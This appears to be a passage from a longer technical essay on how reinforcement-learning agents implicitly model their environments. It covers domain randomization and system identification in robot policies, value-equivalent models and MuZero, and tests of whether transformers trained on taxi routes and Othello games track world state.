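Robot developers often train a policy in a simulator, because real robots are slow and break. No simulator has exactly the right masses and friction, so a policy that relies on the simulated values may fail on the robot. *Domain randomization* addresses this problem by drawing new values at random for each training episode. Training then looks for a single policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward over all the draws:

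$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi,\mu\Big]\Big].$$

Here $\mu$ is the list of physical parameters, which the policy does not receive, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) traces the idea of randomizing simulators to the 1990s, when researchers added random noise to simulated sensors and motors.

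The parameters usually stay fixed throughout an episode, and the robot's actions provide information about them. If a push moves an object less than usual, the object is probably heavy or the table rough. A policy with memory can store this information, and training will reinforce doing so if it raises the reward. The policy then performs a kind of system identification, estimating a system's unknown parameters from its responses, although nobody designed it to. In Richens and Everitt's causal-model theorem, by contrast, the agent receives a description of each change. Whether training forces a policy to identify anything depends on the range of the parameters and the standard of success.

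### When one fixed rule is enough

Suppose a policy has to bring $x$ to zero in the system

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + b\,u(t),$$

where $b$ is constant within an episode but unknown. If $b$ is between 0.5 and 1.5, the rule $u = -x$ gives $x(t+1) = (1-b)\,x(t)$. The error at least halves at every step, whatever $b$ is, so the policy needs neither a memory nor an estimate of $b$.

This remains true over a much wider range of $b$, as long as $b$ stays positive. For $b$ between 0.1 and 10, the rule $u = -0.198\,x$ still shrinks the error at every step, but by only 2% in the worst case, so the error can take about 230 steps to fall to 1% of its initial size. A policy with memory can calculate $b = (x(1)-x(0))/u(0)$ after its first action, then apply $u(1) = -x(1)/b$ to bring the error to zero at the second step. A deadline of ten steps would therefore exclude every fixed linear rule, while a requirement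 to succeed eventually would not.

Training for average reward can also favour identification without guaranteeing it. Suppose $b$ is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5, $x$ starts at 1, and the penalty is the sum of the squared errors. The rule $u=-x$ has an average penalty of 1.099. A policy that makes the same first move and then uses the measured value of $b$ has an average penalty of 1.083. Training might never find this 1.4% improvement, and a developer might not notice that it was missing.

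### When no fixed linear rule works

Now let $b$ be either 1 or −1. The rule $u=-kx$ multiplies the error by $1-k$ when $b=1$ and by $1+k$ when $b=-1$. The error shrinks only if $k$ is between 0 and 2 when $b=1$, and only if $k$ is between −2 and 0 when $b=-1$, so no value of $k$ works for both. The integrator in the heated room has the same weakness, since it works for any positive heater strength but not for a negative one.

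A policy with memory can set $u(0)=1$ and record whether $x$ rises or falls, which reveals the sign of $b$. It then uses $u=-x$ if $x$ rose and $u=x$ if $x$ fell, which brings $x$ to zero at the next step. The sign of $b$ is the only bit it has to store. Like the integrator's stored value, this bit stays constant because what it represents is constant.

A policy without memory can use the plant to store information if its rule is nonlinear, much as the water tank supplied its controller with an integrator. Suppose the policy uses $u=-x$ when the size of $x$ is between ¼ and ½, 1 and 2, 4 and 8, 16 and 32, and so on, and $u=x$ otherwise. If its first move has the wrong sign, $x$ doubles and lands in the next band, where the rule is reversed, so the second move brings $x$ to zero. The doubled value of $x$ records that the first move failed. This rule is contrived, but it shows that a policy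 can correct for a wrong sign even when someone searching the policy would find no stored sign.

### The general condition

A policy has to identify something about the parameter when no single rule based on the current observation meets the required standard across the whole range. One can then divide the range into groups of values, each with a single rule that works for all of them. The policy has to distinguish the groups, using its memory or the state of the plant, but not the values within a group. With $b$ between 0.5 and 1.5, one group is enough, and with $b=\pm1$ there are two. A stricter standard generally requires more groups. Nayebi's theorem about memory is similar in that an agent has to distinguish two histories only if they require different bets.

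The standard must also be achievable, which means that the policy can find out which group it is in before it does too much damage. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, make this precise for a finite set of simulators, one of which matches the real environment exactly. They compare the best policy for the average simulator with the best policy for the real environment over $H$ steps:

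- Without memory, the loss can grow in proportion to $H$ in the worst case, because the policy goes on making the same mistake.
- With memory, the loss grows roughly as $\sqrt H$ at most, provided the policy can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time.
- If every two simulators also differ clearly in the effect of at least one action, the loss grows only as a power of $\log H$.

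The condition that every state be reachable from every other rules out irreversible mistakes. Without it, a robot could fall off a cliff while testing the ground's grip and be unable to use what it learned.

To prove the logarithmic bound, Chen and colleagues construct a policy that visits the most informative states, eliminates simulators that don't fit the results, and then acts optimally for the one that remains. They show that the best policy for the average simulator can't do much worse than this one. Explicitly identifying the simulator is therefore sufficient for good performance, but Chen and colleagues point out that they don't know what the best policy does. If two simulators are almost identical, the best policy may never identify which one it is in, and its loss can still be small.

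### A robot arm with and without memory

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained policies in simulation to push a puck to a target, then ran them on a real robot arm without further training. They randomized 95 parameters in the simulation. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from a quarter to four times its usual value, and the puck's friction varied fiftyfold.

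| Policy | Success in randomized simulators | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions as input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, trained without randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The policy without memory succeeded in 83% of the simulated episodes, so a policy seldom needed to identify the parameters, even over this wide range. Memory seems to have helped more on the real arm, where the policy with memory succeeded in 25 of 28 trials and the one without it in 8 of 12, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

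Some of the benefit of randomization also came from learning to tolerate noise rather than from identifying the system. When Peng and colleagues left out the simulated sensor noise, the recurrent policy's success rate on the real arm fell from 89% to 25%. This noise is different at every step, so a policy can't identify it in advance. Peng and colleagues say the recurrent memory implicitly does system identification, but they measured only the policies' performance.

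### Inside the cube-solving hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) examined the memory of a recurrent network trained in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube with a human-like robot hand. Training began with a single simulator, and an algorithm widened the range of each simulator parameter whenever the policy did well at the edge of that range. OpenAI's robotics team hypothesized that a network of finite size can't memorize a separate solution for every simulator in a large enough range, so it has to learn how to adapt.

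The team first tested this by interfering with the policy in 10,000 simulated trials, each of which required it to flip the cube 50 times. Without interference, the first flip was the slowest, and the average time eventually fell by about 1.6 seconds, to 4 seconds per flip. The team then made one of three changes after the 10th flip and again after the 30th:

- Erasing the policy's memory made the next flip slower, though not as slow as the first, and the policy then sped up again.
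- Drawing new physical parameters, with the memory left intact, also slowed the policy temporarily. It caused more failures than erasing the memory did.
- Disabling a random joint of the hand raised the failure rate sharply, and the rate then fell gradually. The policy never quite did as well as in trials where the joint had been broken from the start.

Changing the physical parameters is a better test than erasing the memory, which may also hold short-lived information, such as how the cube is moving. If the memory contains estimates of the old parameters, the change makes them wrong, and the policy should do worse until it corrects them. The rise in failures alone doesn't show that the memory contains such estimates, because trials that reach the 10th flip tend to have easy parameters, and the new ones may be harder. The flip times avoid this problem because the team calculated them only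 from trials that completed all 50 flips. In those trials, the policy became faster between changes, while the physics stayed the same.

The team also trained probes to predict the physical parameters from the policy's memory. At the start of a trial, the probes were little better than chance at predicting whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. A few seconds later, their accuracy was over 80% for the cube's size but only 50–60% for its mass. A related policy that reoriented a solid block stored more information about mass. The team suggests this is because the policy tossed the block, which makes mass more important.

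Another probe was trained to predict which of eight equal intervals contained the cube's size. Its uncertainty fell from 3 bits to about 2, equivalent to ruling out half the intervals, mostly within five seconds. The OpenAI team concludes that the policy stores only what it needs to act optimally. That is plausible, but the probe was trained on the memory at 4.8 seconds into a trial, so it could have missed information stored later in another form. The hand's movements may also never have revealed the size more precisely.

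The range of parameters used in training also seems to matter. For the block policy, the probe's accuracy on size rose from 68% to 83% as that range widened. But these policies came from successive stages of training, so the ones with wider ranges had also trained for longer. A more skilful policy handles the block differently, so its memory may receive more informative observations even if it is no better at storing them.

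### Estimating only what matters for walking

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) built identification into a policy for a four-legged robot. In the first stage of training, an encoder received 17 facts about the simulated environment, including the robot's load, motor strength and ground friction. It compressed these into eight numbers, which the walking policy used as an input. The encoder and policy learned together from the reward for walking. In the second stage, another network learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of the robot's states and actions. The real robot used these estimates.

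In simulated tests with parameters slightly beyond the training range, the success rates were as follows.

| Policy's information about the environment | Success |
|---|---|
| True values of the eight numbers | 76.2% |
| Estimates of the eight numbers | 73.5% |
| None, with a policy trained to be robust | 62.4% |
| Estimates of the original 17 facts | 56.5% |

Estimating all 17 facts led to more falls than estimating nothing, although it earned a slightly higher average reward. Kumar and colleagues explain that different parameters can have the same effect on what the robot senses, so the policy can't always tell them apart from the robot's experience. It doesn't need to if the right action is the same. The eight numbers needn't be physically correct either, because training selects them for the actions they produce. When the real robot stepped onto an oily sheet, two of the estimated numbers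 changed and stayed changed while it adapted and kept walking.

Since the trainers supplied the true parameters, this experiment doesn't show that identification emerges by itself, and there is some evidence against relying on it to do so. Kumar and colleagues found that a single policy that took the recent history as input, without a separate estimator, walked unnaturally and performed poorly. The policy had access to the necessary information, but evidently didn't learn to use it well.

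More recent robotics work also takes deliberate steps to make policies identify the dynamics. According to *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025), researchers typically give a policy the hidden parameters during training and estimate them from its history afterwards. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) slightly widened the range of randomization for a humanoid robot to encourage the policy to make better use of its information about the dynamics. This fits the example with $b$, since a policy gains little from using an estimate if one rule works for the whole range.

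*Poke and Strike* (2025) concerns physical properties that a robot can discover only through movements different from those of its task. The policy for $b=\pm1$ had an easier problem, because any non-zero action revealed the sign of $b$.

### Networks that learn to count

The theoretical argument that such policies estimate what they need to know comes from research on *meta-learning*, which means training a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that training a network with memory in this way pushes it towards the *Bayes-optimal* strategy. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with the right probability for each possible task, updates these probabilities correctly as it makes observations, and acts to maximize expected reward. Its memory needs to hold only *sufficient statistics*, a summary of the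 past that is as useful for the task as the whole record.

For example, suppose a network has to predict the tosses of a coin whose bias is different in each episode, with every bias equally likely. The numbers of heads and tails so far are sufficient for predicting the next toss. After two heads and one tail, the best prediction is a 60% chance of heads, regardless of the order of the tosses.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks of this sort and four tasks of choosing repeatedly between two uncertain sources of reward. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayes-optimal agents. To compare their memories, the researchers trained further networks to translate the states of one agent's memory into the other's, then checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs.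 Translation from the trained network to the Bayes-optimal agent worked well, but translation in the other direction sometimes failed, probably because the trained networks kept information they didn't need, such as the order of the tosses. The researchers note that nothing in the training penalizes this. Wentworth's repaired theorem had to assume minimal memory, which training didn't produce here.

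They also found that, in the tasks with two sources of reward, the memories of untrained networks could often be matched to the Bayes-optimal states about as closely as those of trained ones. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to reach a different state after each sequence of inputs, so its memory preserves the whole sequence, and a flexible enough translator can compute the counts from it. A probe that reads the cube's size from the hand's memory might likewise be doing part of the estimation. Running the probe on an untrained network that receives the same observations would show how much of the probe's accuracy depends on training.

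### A few parameters or a simulator

The experiments suggest that these policies estimate, often only roughly, a few parameters that affect their actions. They provide no evidence that the policies contain a simulator, meaning something that could predict the results of actions the policy has no reason to take. The coin tasks couldn't have produced one, since the network's predictions don't affect the coin. The cube policy might contain one, but a probe that recovers the cube's size doesn't test for it.

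Identification does require some information about the dynamics. To infer $b$ from a change in $x$, a policy must in effect use the fact that the change equals $b\,u$. But it can infer $b$ from the response and use it to choose the next action without ever predicting a response. The eight numbers in the walking robot work this way. The policy uses them to choose how to move on a slippery floor, and nothing in their training requires them to predict where a foot would slide.

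Suppose two policies are trained on $b=\pm1$. One stores only the sign of $b$, while the other stores its measured value and applies $u=-x/b$. They perform equally well in training but can behave differently outside the training range. If $b$ is 3, the first policy applies $u=-x$, which gives $x(t+1)=-2x(t)$, so the error doubles in size at every step, while the second still brings it to zero. Training on only $b=\pm1$ gives no reason to prefer the second policy, and a limit on memory would favour the first.

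Bayes-optimality doesn't prevent this failure, because it is relative to the distribution of training tasks. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. An agent that is certain $b$ must be 1 or −1 can't conclude from a surprisingly large response that $b$ is 3. Randomizing $b$ over a wide range of positive and negative values, with a short deadline, would force a policy to store more than the sign. The policy would still need to store only $b$, and only as precisely as the deadline requires.

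## The least an agent must model to decide well

The eight numbers in the walking robot don't have to describe the robot's surroundings correctly, as long as they lead to the right movements. When a system plans with an explicit model, we can similarly ask how wrong the model can be before the plans suffer. In reinforcement learning, the answer usually depends on which policies and goals the model has to support.

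### Value equivalence

The *value* $v_\pi(s)$ of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the total reward the policy can expect from there on, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Many planning algorithms start with a guess $v$ at these values and improve it with the *Bellman update*,

$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb E\big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\, v(s')\,\big],$$

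where $a$ is the action the policy takes in $s$, $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next state. An agent that doesn't know the environment's rewards and transition probabilities can use those of a model instead, which gives a different update, $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model *value equivalent* to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, if

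$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v=\mathcal T_\pi v\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and }v\in\mathcal V .$$

This condition concerns only averages. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. A model in which it always leads to a third state, worth 5, gives the same update, even though it always predicts the wrong next state. Now add to $\mathcal V$ a function that gives the three states the values 0, 10 and 8. The environment's average is still 5 but the model's is 8, so the model no longer meets the condition.

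Adding policies or functions can only reduce the set of acceptable models. Grimm and colleagues put a limit on how many remain. If the rewards are known and the environment has $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, then $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A|-mk\big)$$

degrees of freedom in the transition probabilities. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 1,900 degrees of freedom to begin with. One policy and 20 functions can leave up to 1,600 of them, because a single policy may try only one action in each state. Five policies that together try every action everywhere leave at most 1,000 with ten functions, and none with 20. At that point only the true model is acceptable.

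When a model's capacity is limited, an agent can sometimes plan better with a model that is less accurate about the environment. Grimm and colleagues trained models that were too small to represent their environments exactly, some to fit the observed transitions as closely as possible and others to be value equivalent. In simple tasks, such as finding a way through four rooms or balancing a pole, planning with the value-equivalent models generally earned more reward, especially when the models were very small.

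Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relax the condition to require only that the model give each policy in $\Pi$ its true value, $\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi$. If this holds for every deterministic policy, then the best policy according to the model is also the best in the environment. Without further information about the environment, they argue, one can't leave out any deterministic policy, because it might be the only optimal one. A model can meet the relaxed condition with wrong dynamics. In a model they trained for the four rooms, the agent moves diagonally, which the real environment doesn't allow, but the errors balance out in the values.

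### Five positions and eight colours

Suppose a robot moves left or right along a corridor of five squares, in front of a screen that shows one of eight colours. The screen cycles through the colours in a fixed order, one per step, whatever the robot does. The robot can also press a button. On the last square, this earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode; elsewhere it does nothing. The discount factor is 0.9. A full model has $5\times 8=40$ states, not counting the end of the episode.

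A model with only five states, one for each position, gives the right value for every policy that ignores colour. For example, from the second square, "go right to the end, then press" involves three moves before the press, so it is worth $0.9^3=0.729$ regardless of the colour. Grimm and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If some feature, such as the background of an image, never affects the values of the policies in question, a model can give that feature any dynamics at all. A model of the corridor could have a screen that is always red.

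The small model can't evaluate policies that react to colour, such as "press only on red", because their value depends on how soon red will appear. But this does no harm here, because none of them is better than the best policy that ignores colour.

A second goal is to press the button while the screen is red. Pressing on the last square still ends the episode, but it earns nothing unless the screen is red. For this goal, "Go right, then press" is worth 0.729 from one starting colour and nothing from the other seven, so no single value for the second square is correct. A planner with five states could at best treat each press as having a one-in-eight chance of success. To it, waiting would not seem to improve that chance, so the robot would press as soon as it arrived. If every starting colour is equally likely, this plan is worth 0.09 on average from the second square, while going to the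 end and waiting for red always succeeds and is worth 0.52 on average.

### Merging states and summarizing histories

*Bisimulation*, another criterion for simplifying a model, merges two states if every action gives them the same immediate reward and the same probability of moving to each merged group. One can find the groups by starting with a coarse division and repeatedly splitting any group whose states fail this test.

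For the goal of pressing on red, the model must separate the rewarded state (the last square with a red screen) from the rest. It must then split the remaining states according to whether some action leads to the rewarded state, and so on. With the fixed cycle of colours, this continues until all 40 states are separate, because each colour is a different number of steps away from red. If the screen instead showed a new random colour at every step, the splitting would stop at six states, because the present colour would matter only on the last square, and only as "red" or "not red". The same goal can therefore add one state to the five-state model or 35, depending on how the colours change.

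Grimm and colleagues explain that bisimulation concerns how to represent states, while proper value equivalence concerns what a model must get right once the representation is fixed. Bisimulation also has a graded version, a metric that measures how close two states are to being bisimilar.

In partially observed environments, an *information state* plays a similar role. It summarises the past well enough to predict the next reward and its own next value. If the robot knew its starting square but couldn't see its position afterwards, and only had to press the button, it could track its moves and forget the colours. A belief state would also have to include the colour, because it must predict everything that follows from an action.

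An *approximate information state* makes these predictions with small errors. Suppose it predicts its own next value perfectly but can be wrong about each reward by up to 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.9, its estimate of a policy's value is wrong by at most $0.01/(1-0.9)=0.1$.

### What MuZero's model contains

DeepMind's program MuZero plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games by planning with a model that isn't trained to reproduce its surroundings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that MuZero learns three functions instead of a simulator that predicts pixels. One converts observations into a list of numbers, the *latent state*. Another takes a latent state and an action and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The third predicts the value of a latent state and suggests promising actions. The functions are trained to predict rewards, values and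 actions accurately a few steps ahead, and the latent state doesn't have to resemble the board or the screen.

Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, training MuZero also reduces its model's error in proper value equivalence for the policy MuZero is currently following. Their result does not cover other policies.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared MuZero's models with the real dynamics in a pole-balancing task, a lunar landing game and the Atari game Breakout. For MuZero's own policy, the predicted rewards were almost exact over short horizons and less accurate over longer ones. The errors were larger for action sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training were poor at evaluating the better policies that the agent later learned.

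This limits what MuZero can discover by planning. He and colleagues ran its search without its learned value estimates or its suggestions about which actions to try. The search failed completely in the landing game and in Breakout. In the pole task it had some success, but far less than the same search with the real dynamics. When they restored only the suggested actions, planning did better than following those suggestions alone in the pole and landing tasks, but not in Breakout. They conclude that the suggestions keep the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate. The model is least reliable for predicting the results of unusual behaviour.

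Training on more policies seems to help a little. Grimm and colleagues required MuZero's model to also give the right values for the agent's past policies, which slightly raised its median score across 57 Atari games.

MuZero's latent states can contain more structure than its minimal training requirements suggest. In a task where an underpowered car has to get out of a valley, *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) found that the latent states were grouped by how the car moves between them, even though the only training signal was the reward.

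In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder alongside MuZero to turn its latent states into pictures. In Go and in Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row, the pictures matched the real game fairly well even many moves ahead. In three Atari games, they got worse once the model ran beyond the five steps used in training. An ordinary MuZero probably stores less visual detail than these pictures suggest, because training the decoder also adjusted the latent states to retain such detail.

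In Gomoku, MuZero's search also considered moves after the game was over. The pictures of these impossible positions were blurred, but the predicted outcome stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end. The model didn't need to represent the rule that a game stops, because breaking it didn't affect the prediction of who had won. Guei and colleagues also found that errors in value partly cancel when the search averages over many positions. Longer searches improved MuZero's play in Go and Gomoku, but its performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move.

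When the model can itself involve chance, training of this kind can even favour a wrong model over the true one. In the earlier example, an action leads to a state worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. The loss compares the value of a next state drawn from the model with the value of one drawn from the environment. For the true model, these values differ by 10 half the time, so the average squared difference is 50. For the false model, which always predicts a state worth 5, it is 25. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove that this loss penalizes variation in the model's predictions, and they propose subtracting the penalty. They also prove that a deterministic model can be sufficient for accurate values in a random environment, which helps to explain why MuZero works without representing chance.

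### Why wide goals require a full model

Richens and colleagues' theorem shows that a full transition model can be recovered from an agent that succeeds at enough goals, whereas a value-equivalent model may be wrong about most transitions. Both results are correct, and they are consistent because they concern different ranges of goals.

A value function that equals 1 in a single state $s'$ and 0 everywhere else shows the connection most simply. If the reward is zero, its Bellman update for an action $a$ in state $s$ is $\gamma P(s'\mid s,a)$, so a model that gets this update right must have the right probability of reaching $s'$. Correct updates for one such function per state, with policies that try every action, determine the entire transition model. A wide family of goals constrains the model in a similar way, but a single reward may involve only a few value functions.

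A policy, in contrast, only has to choose the better action, so Richens and colleagues need longer goals to determine the same probabilities.

In the corridor, goals that mention only position can reveal how the robot's actions change its position, but no number of them can reveal anything about the colours. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Zhu (2026) likewise writes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment, and that different models may represent different parts in different detail. Khetarpal and colleagues' partial models omit actions that wouldn't have their intended effect, while the five-state model omits a feature of the environment.

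### When two agents make the same distinctions

Nayebi also proves that agents with minimal memory must agree on the distinctions their tasks require. For each history of observations and actions, label every test "yes" if its chance of success is at least, say, 60%, "no" if it is at most 40%, and "unclear" otherwise. The theorem then assumes that:

- both agents face the same tests, and their average regret approaches zero;
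- each agent's memory is the same after any two histories that have the same labels on every test;
- whenever two histories have different labels, the tests include some for which one history clearly calls for "yes" and the other for "no".

Low regret prevents an agent from merging histories with different labels, and minimality prevents it from separating histories with the same labels. Two agents that meet both conditions therefore divide the histories in the same way, so we can translate either agent's memory into the other's.

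For example, suppose two robots see their starting square and the colour on the screen, and then lose their sensors. If they are tested only on where a few moves would take them, each robot's memory has five states, though the labels may differ. If they are also tested on which colour will appear, each memory has 40 states.

This agreement concerns decisions, not degrees of belief, since chances of 70% and 90% both get the label "yes". Minimality is also a strong assumption. The networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained to predict coin tosses kept unnecessary information, and two such networks could differ in what extra information they kept.

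### The parallel with the controller

The linear internal model principle similarly requires a controller to copy the exosystem but not the plant. The colours in the corridor are like an exosystem because they follow their own law whatever the robot does. Having to press on red doesn't by itself require the robot to learn that law. If the robot can see the screen, it can go to the last square, wait, and press when red appears. An accurate model of values needs all 40 states because it must track how far away red is, but the robot can act optimally by recognizing red when it comes.

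If the robot loses sight of the screen after its first move, it has to track the cycle in memory, and part of that memory must change by the same law as the colours. A controller that receives only the error must similarly rely on its memory once the error reaches zero.

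## Sequence models with incoherent world models

A *sequence model* receives a series of symbols, called *tokens*, and predicts the next one. Like the robot that can no longer see the screen, it can't observe the state of the world directly, so it has to work it out from the tokens so far. Most large language models are *transformers*, a type of sequence model that can access every earlier token when making each prediction.

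*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests of whether sequence models track the underlying state. Several models that were almost perfect on ordinary sequences did badly on these tests. This seems to conflict with the theorems that derive world models from competence.

### Two histories, one state

Vafa and colleagues consider worlds with finitely many states, in which each token either leads to a definite next state or is illegal. Their tests rely on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages. It implies that, in the simplest description of such a world, two histories lead to the same state if and only if they allow exactly the same continuations.

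For example, suppose a bus card holds at most two rides and starts full. The token R uses one ride, and T tops the card up to two.

| Rides left | Legal next tokens | State after R | State after T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | R, T | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | R, T | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | T | R is illegal | 2 |

The same next tokens are legal for a card with one ride and a card with two, so distinguishing them takes a longer continuation such as RR, which is legal only with two rides.

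The *compression test* takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold such as 1%. The *distinction test* takes two histories that lead to different states and compares the model's distinguishing continuations with the real ones, where a distinguishing continuation is a shortest one that is accepted after one history but not the other. *Recall* is the share of the real distinguishing continuations that the model reproduces, and *precision* is the share of the model's distinguishing continuations that are real.

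Suppose a model always gives T a probability of 60% and R a probability of 40%. Its most likely token is always legal, so it passes the usual check on sequence models. It also passes every compression test, because it accepts every sequence. But it accepts RR whether the card has two rides or one, so its recall for those two states is zero.

A second model allows only two rides in total, as if topping up had no effect. It correctly accepts RR at the start and rejects it after one ride. But the histories R and RTR both leave one ride on the card, and the model accepts another ride after R but not after RTR, so it fails the compression test. It also draws false distinctions between the start and the history R. It accepts RR, RTR and TRR at the start and rejects all three after R, but only RR is really illegal after R, so its precision on continuations of up to three tokens is one third.

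The usual check can miss much larger failures. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "north, north-east, east". The researchers trained one transformer on the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, a second on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third on random walks. The first two gave similar results. The sequences did not include the intersections along the way or the turns available at each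 one, so the models had to infer both from the starting point and the directions so far.

Every model's top prediction was legal nearly 100% of the time. The models' routes between new pairs of points were valid in 96% to 99% of cases, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one in 97% of cases. The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination.

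| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% chance | 0% | 97% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

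The shortest routes in the training data have about 38 turns on average. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of routes that long have no detours, which is close to the 69% of the model's routes that were valid. A single detour therefore seems to have almost always made a route invalid.

The compression and distinction scores are harder to interpret. Even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would have low recall, because it should give almost no probability to legal turns that lead the wrong way. Two histories fail the compression test if the model treats even one of 30 sampled continuations differently after one than after the other. If such inconsistencies were independent, a model that was consistent on 98% of continuations would score only about 0.5. The detour results are better evidence of a fault, because that test requires only that the model reach its destination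 legally.

The researchers also reconstructed the map that each model's routes implied. Their algorithm started from the real intersections and added a false street only when a route contained an illegal turn, choosing the street that made as much of the remaining route legal as possible. Even for the random-walk model, the reconstructed map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. When the researchers instead put random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were evidently more systematic than random slips.

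### The map inside the random-walk model

A map reconstructed from a model's errors may differ from the map the model uses. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate representation of Manhattan in the activations of the random-walk model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could use the activations to tell, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there.

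They also tested whether the model uses this information. When they changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, the model often output the turn that would reach the destination from there. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, which is a lenient standard. In a stricter test, they inserted an intersection into the activations, gave the model a turn, and measured which intersection's representation grew most. The correct next intersection grew most for 77% of streets and was among the top five for 93%.

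The model chooses between legal turns using what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a representation of the destination's direction. Without the compass, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. The map and compass together come close to a used model, because they guide the model's turns and the map also helps it track its position. But the model follows the compass rather than searching the map for a route, so the two don't amount to the planner and world model that Wentworth has in mind.

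Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to overlap between the representations of different intersections. If the signal for the taxi's position weakens, the representation of a wrong intersection can become the strongest, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only there. The signal is especially weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of ordinary cases but 5.4% of those in the map-reconstruction test. Removing the interference caused by the overlap reduced the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

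They also question what the compression test measures. In all 146 pairs of histories they examined, the activations gave the correct shared intersection after both histories, although 94 pairs failed the test. Moving the destination further away reduced the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17, even though the histories were the same. The low scores seem to come from the model losing track of its position later in the ride.

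This explanation applies to the random-walk model, which already handled detours well, but not to the model trained on shortest routes. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens, 2025) reports a similar contrast in small transformers on grids. A model trained on random exploration developed a map-like representation, while models trained to produce shortest paths learned a method that depended on the path taken. Further training on random walks helped one of the shortest-path models generalize but didn't change its method.

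### Othello, chess and belief states

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained transformers on lists of moves from Othello, one on championship games and another on randomly generated games. Probes could read the board from the activations. When the researchers edited the activations to encode a different board, the predicted moves changed to match. Adam Karvonen later found that probes could also recover the board from a model trained on chess games.

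Vafa and colleagues found a large difference between Li's two Othello models, which did about equally well on the older tests. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall, while the model trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. When the researchers replaced 10% of each model's moves with random legal ones, 97% of the random-game model's games remained valid, compared with 5% of the championship model's. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa explains that random players make bad moves that champions would avoid, so their games show the full range of legal moves.

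*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests what models learn from small amounts of new data. The researchers gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned an Othello transformer on 100 examples. If the model generalizes by board, it should give the same label to any two histories that lead to the same board. Its labels for different boards should also vary independently when the researchers repeat the experiment with new random labels. On scales where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for the first property and 0.62 for the second. A transformer with no previous Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

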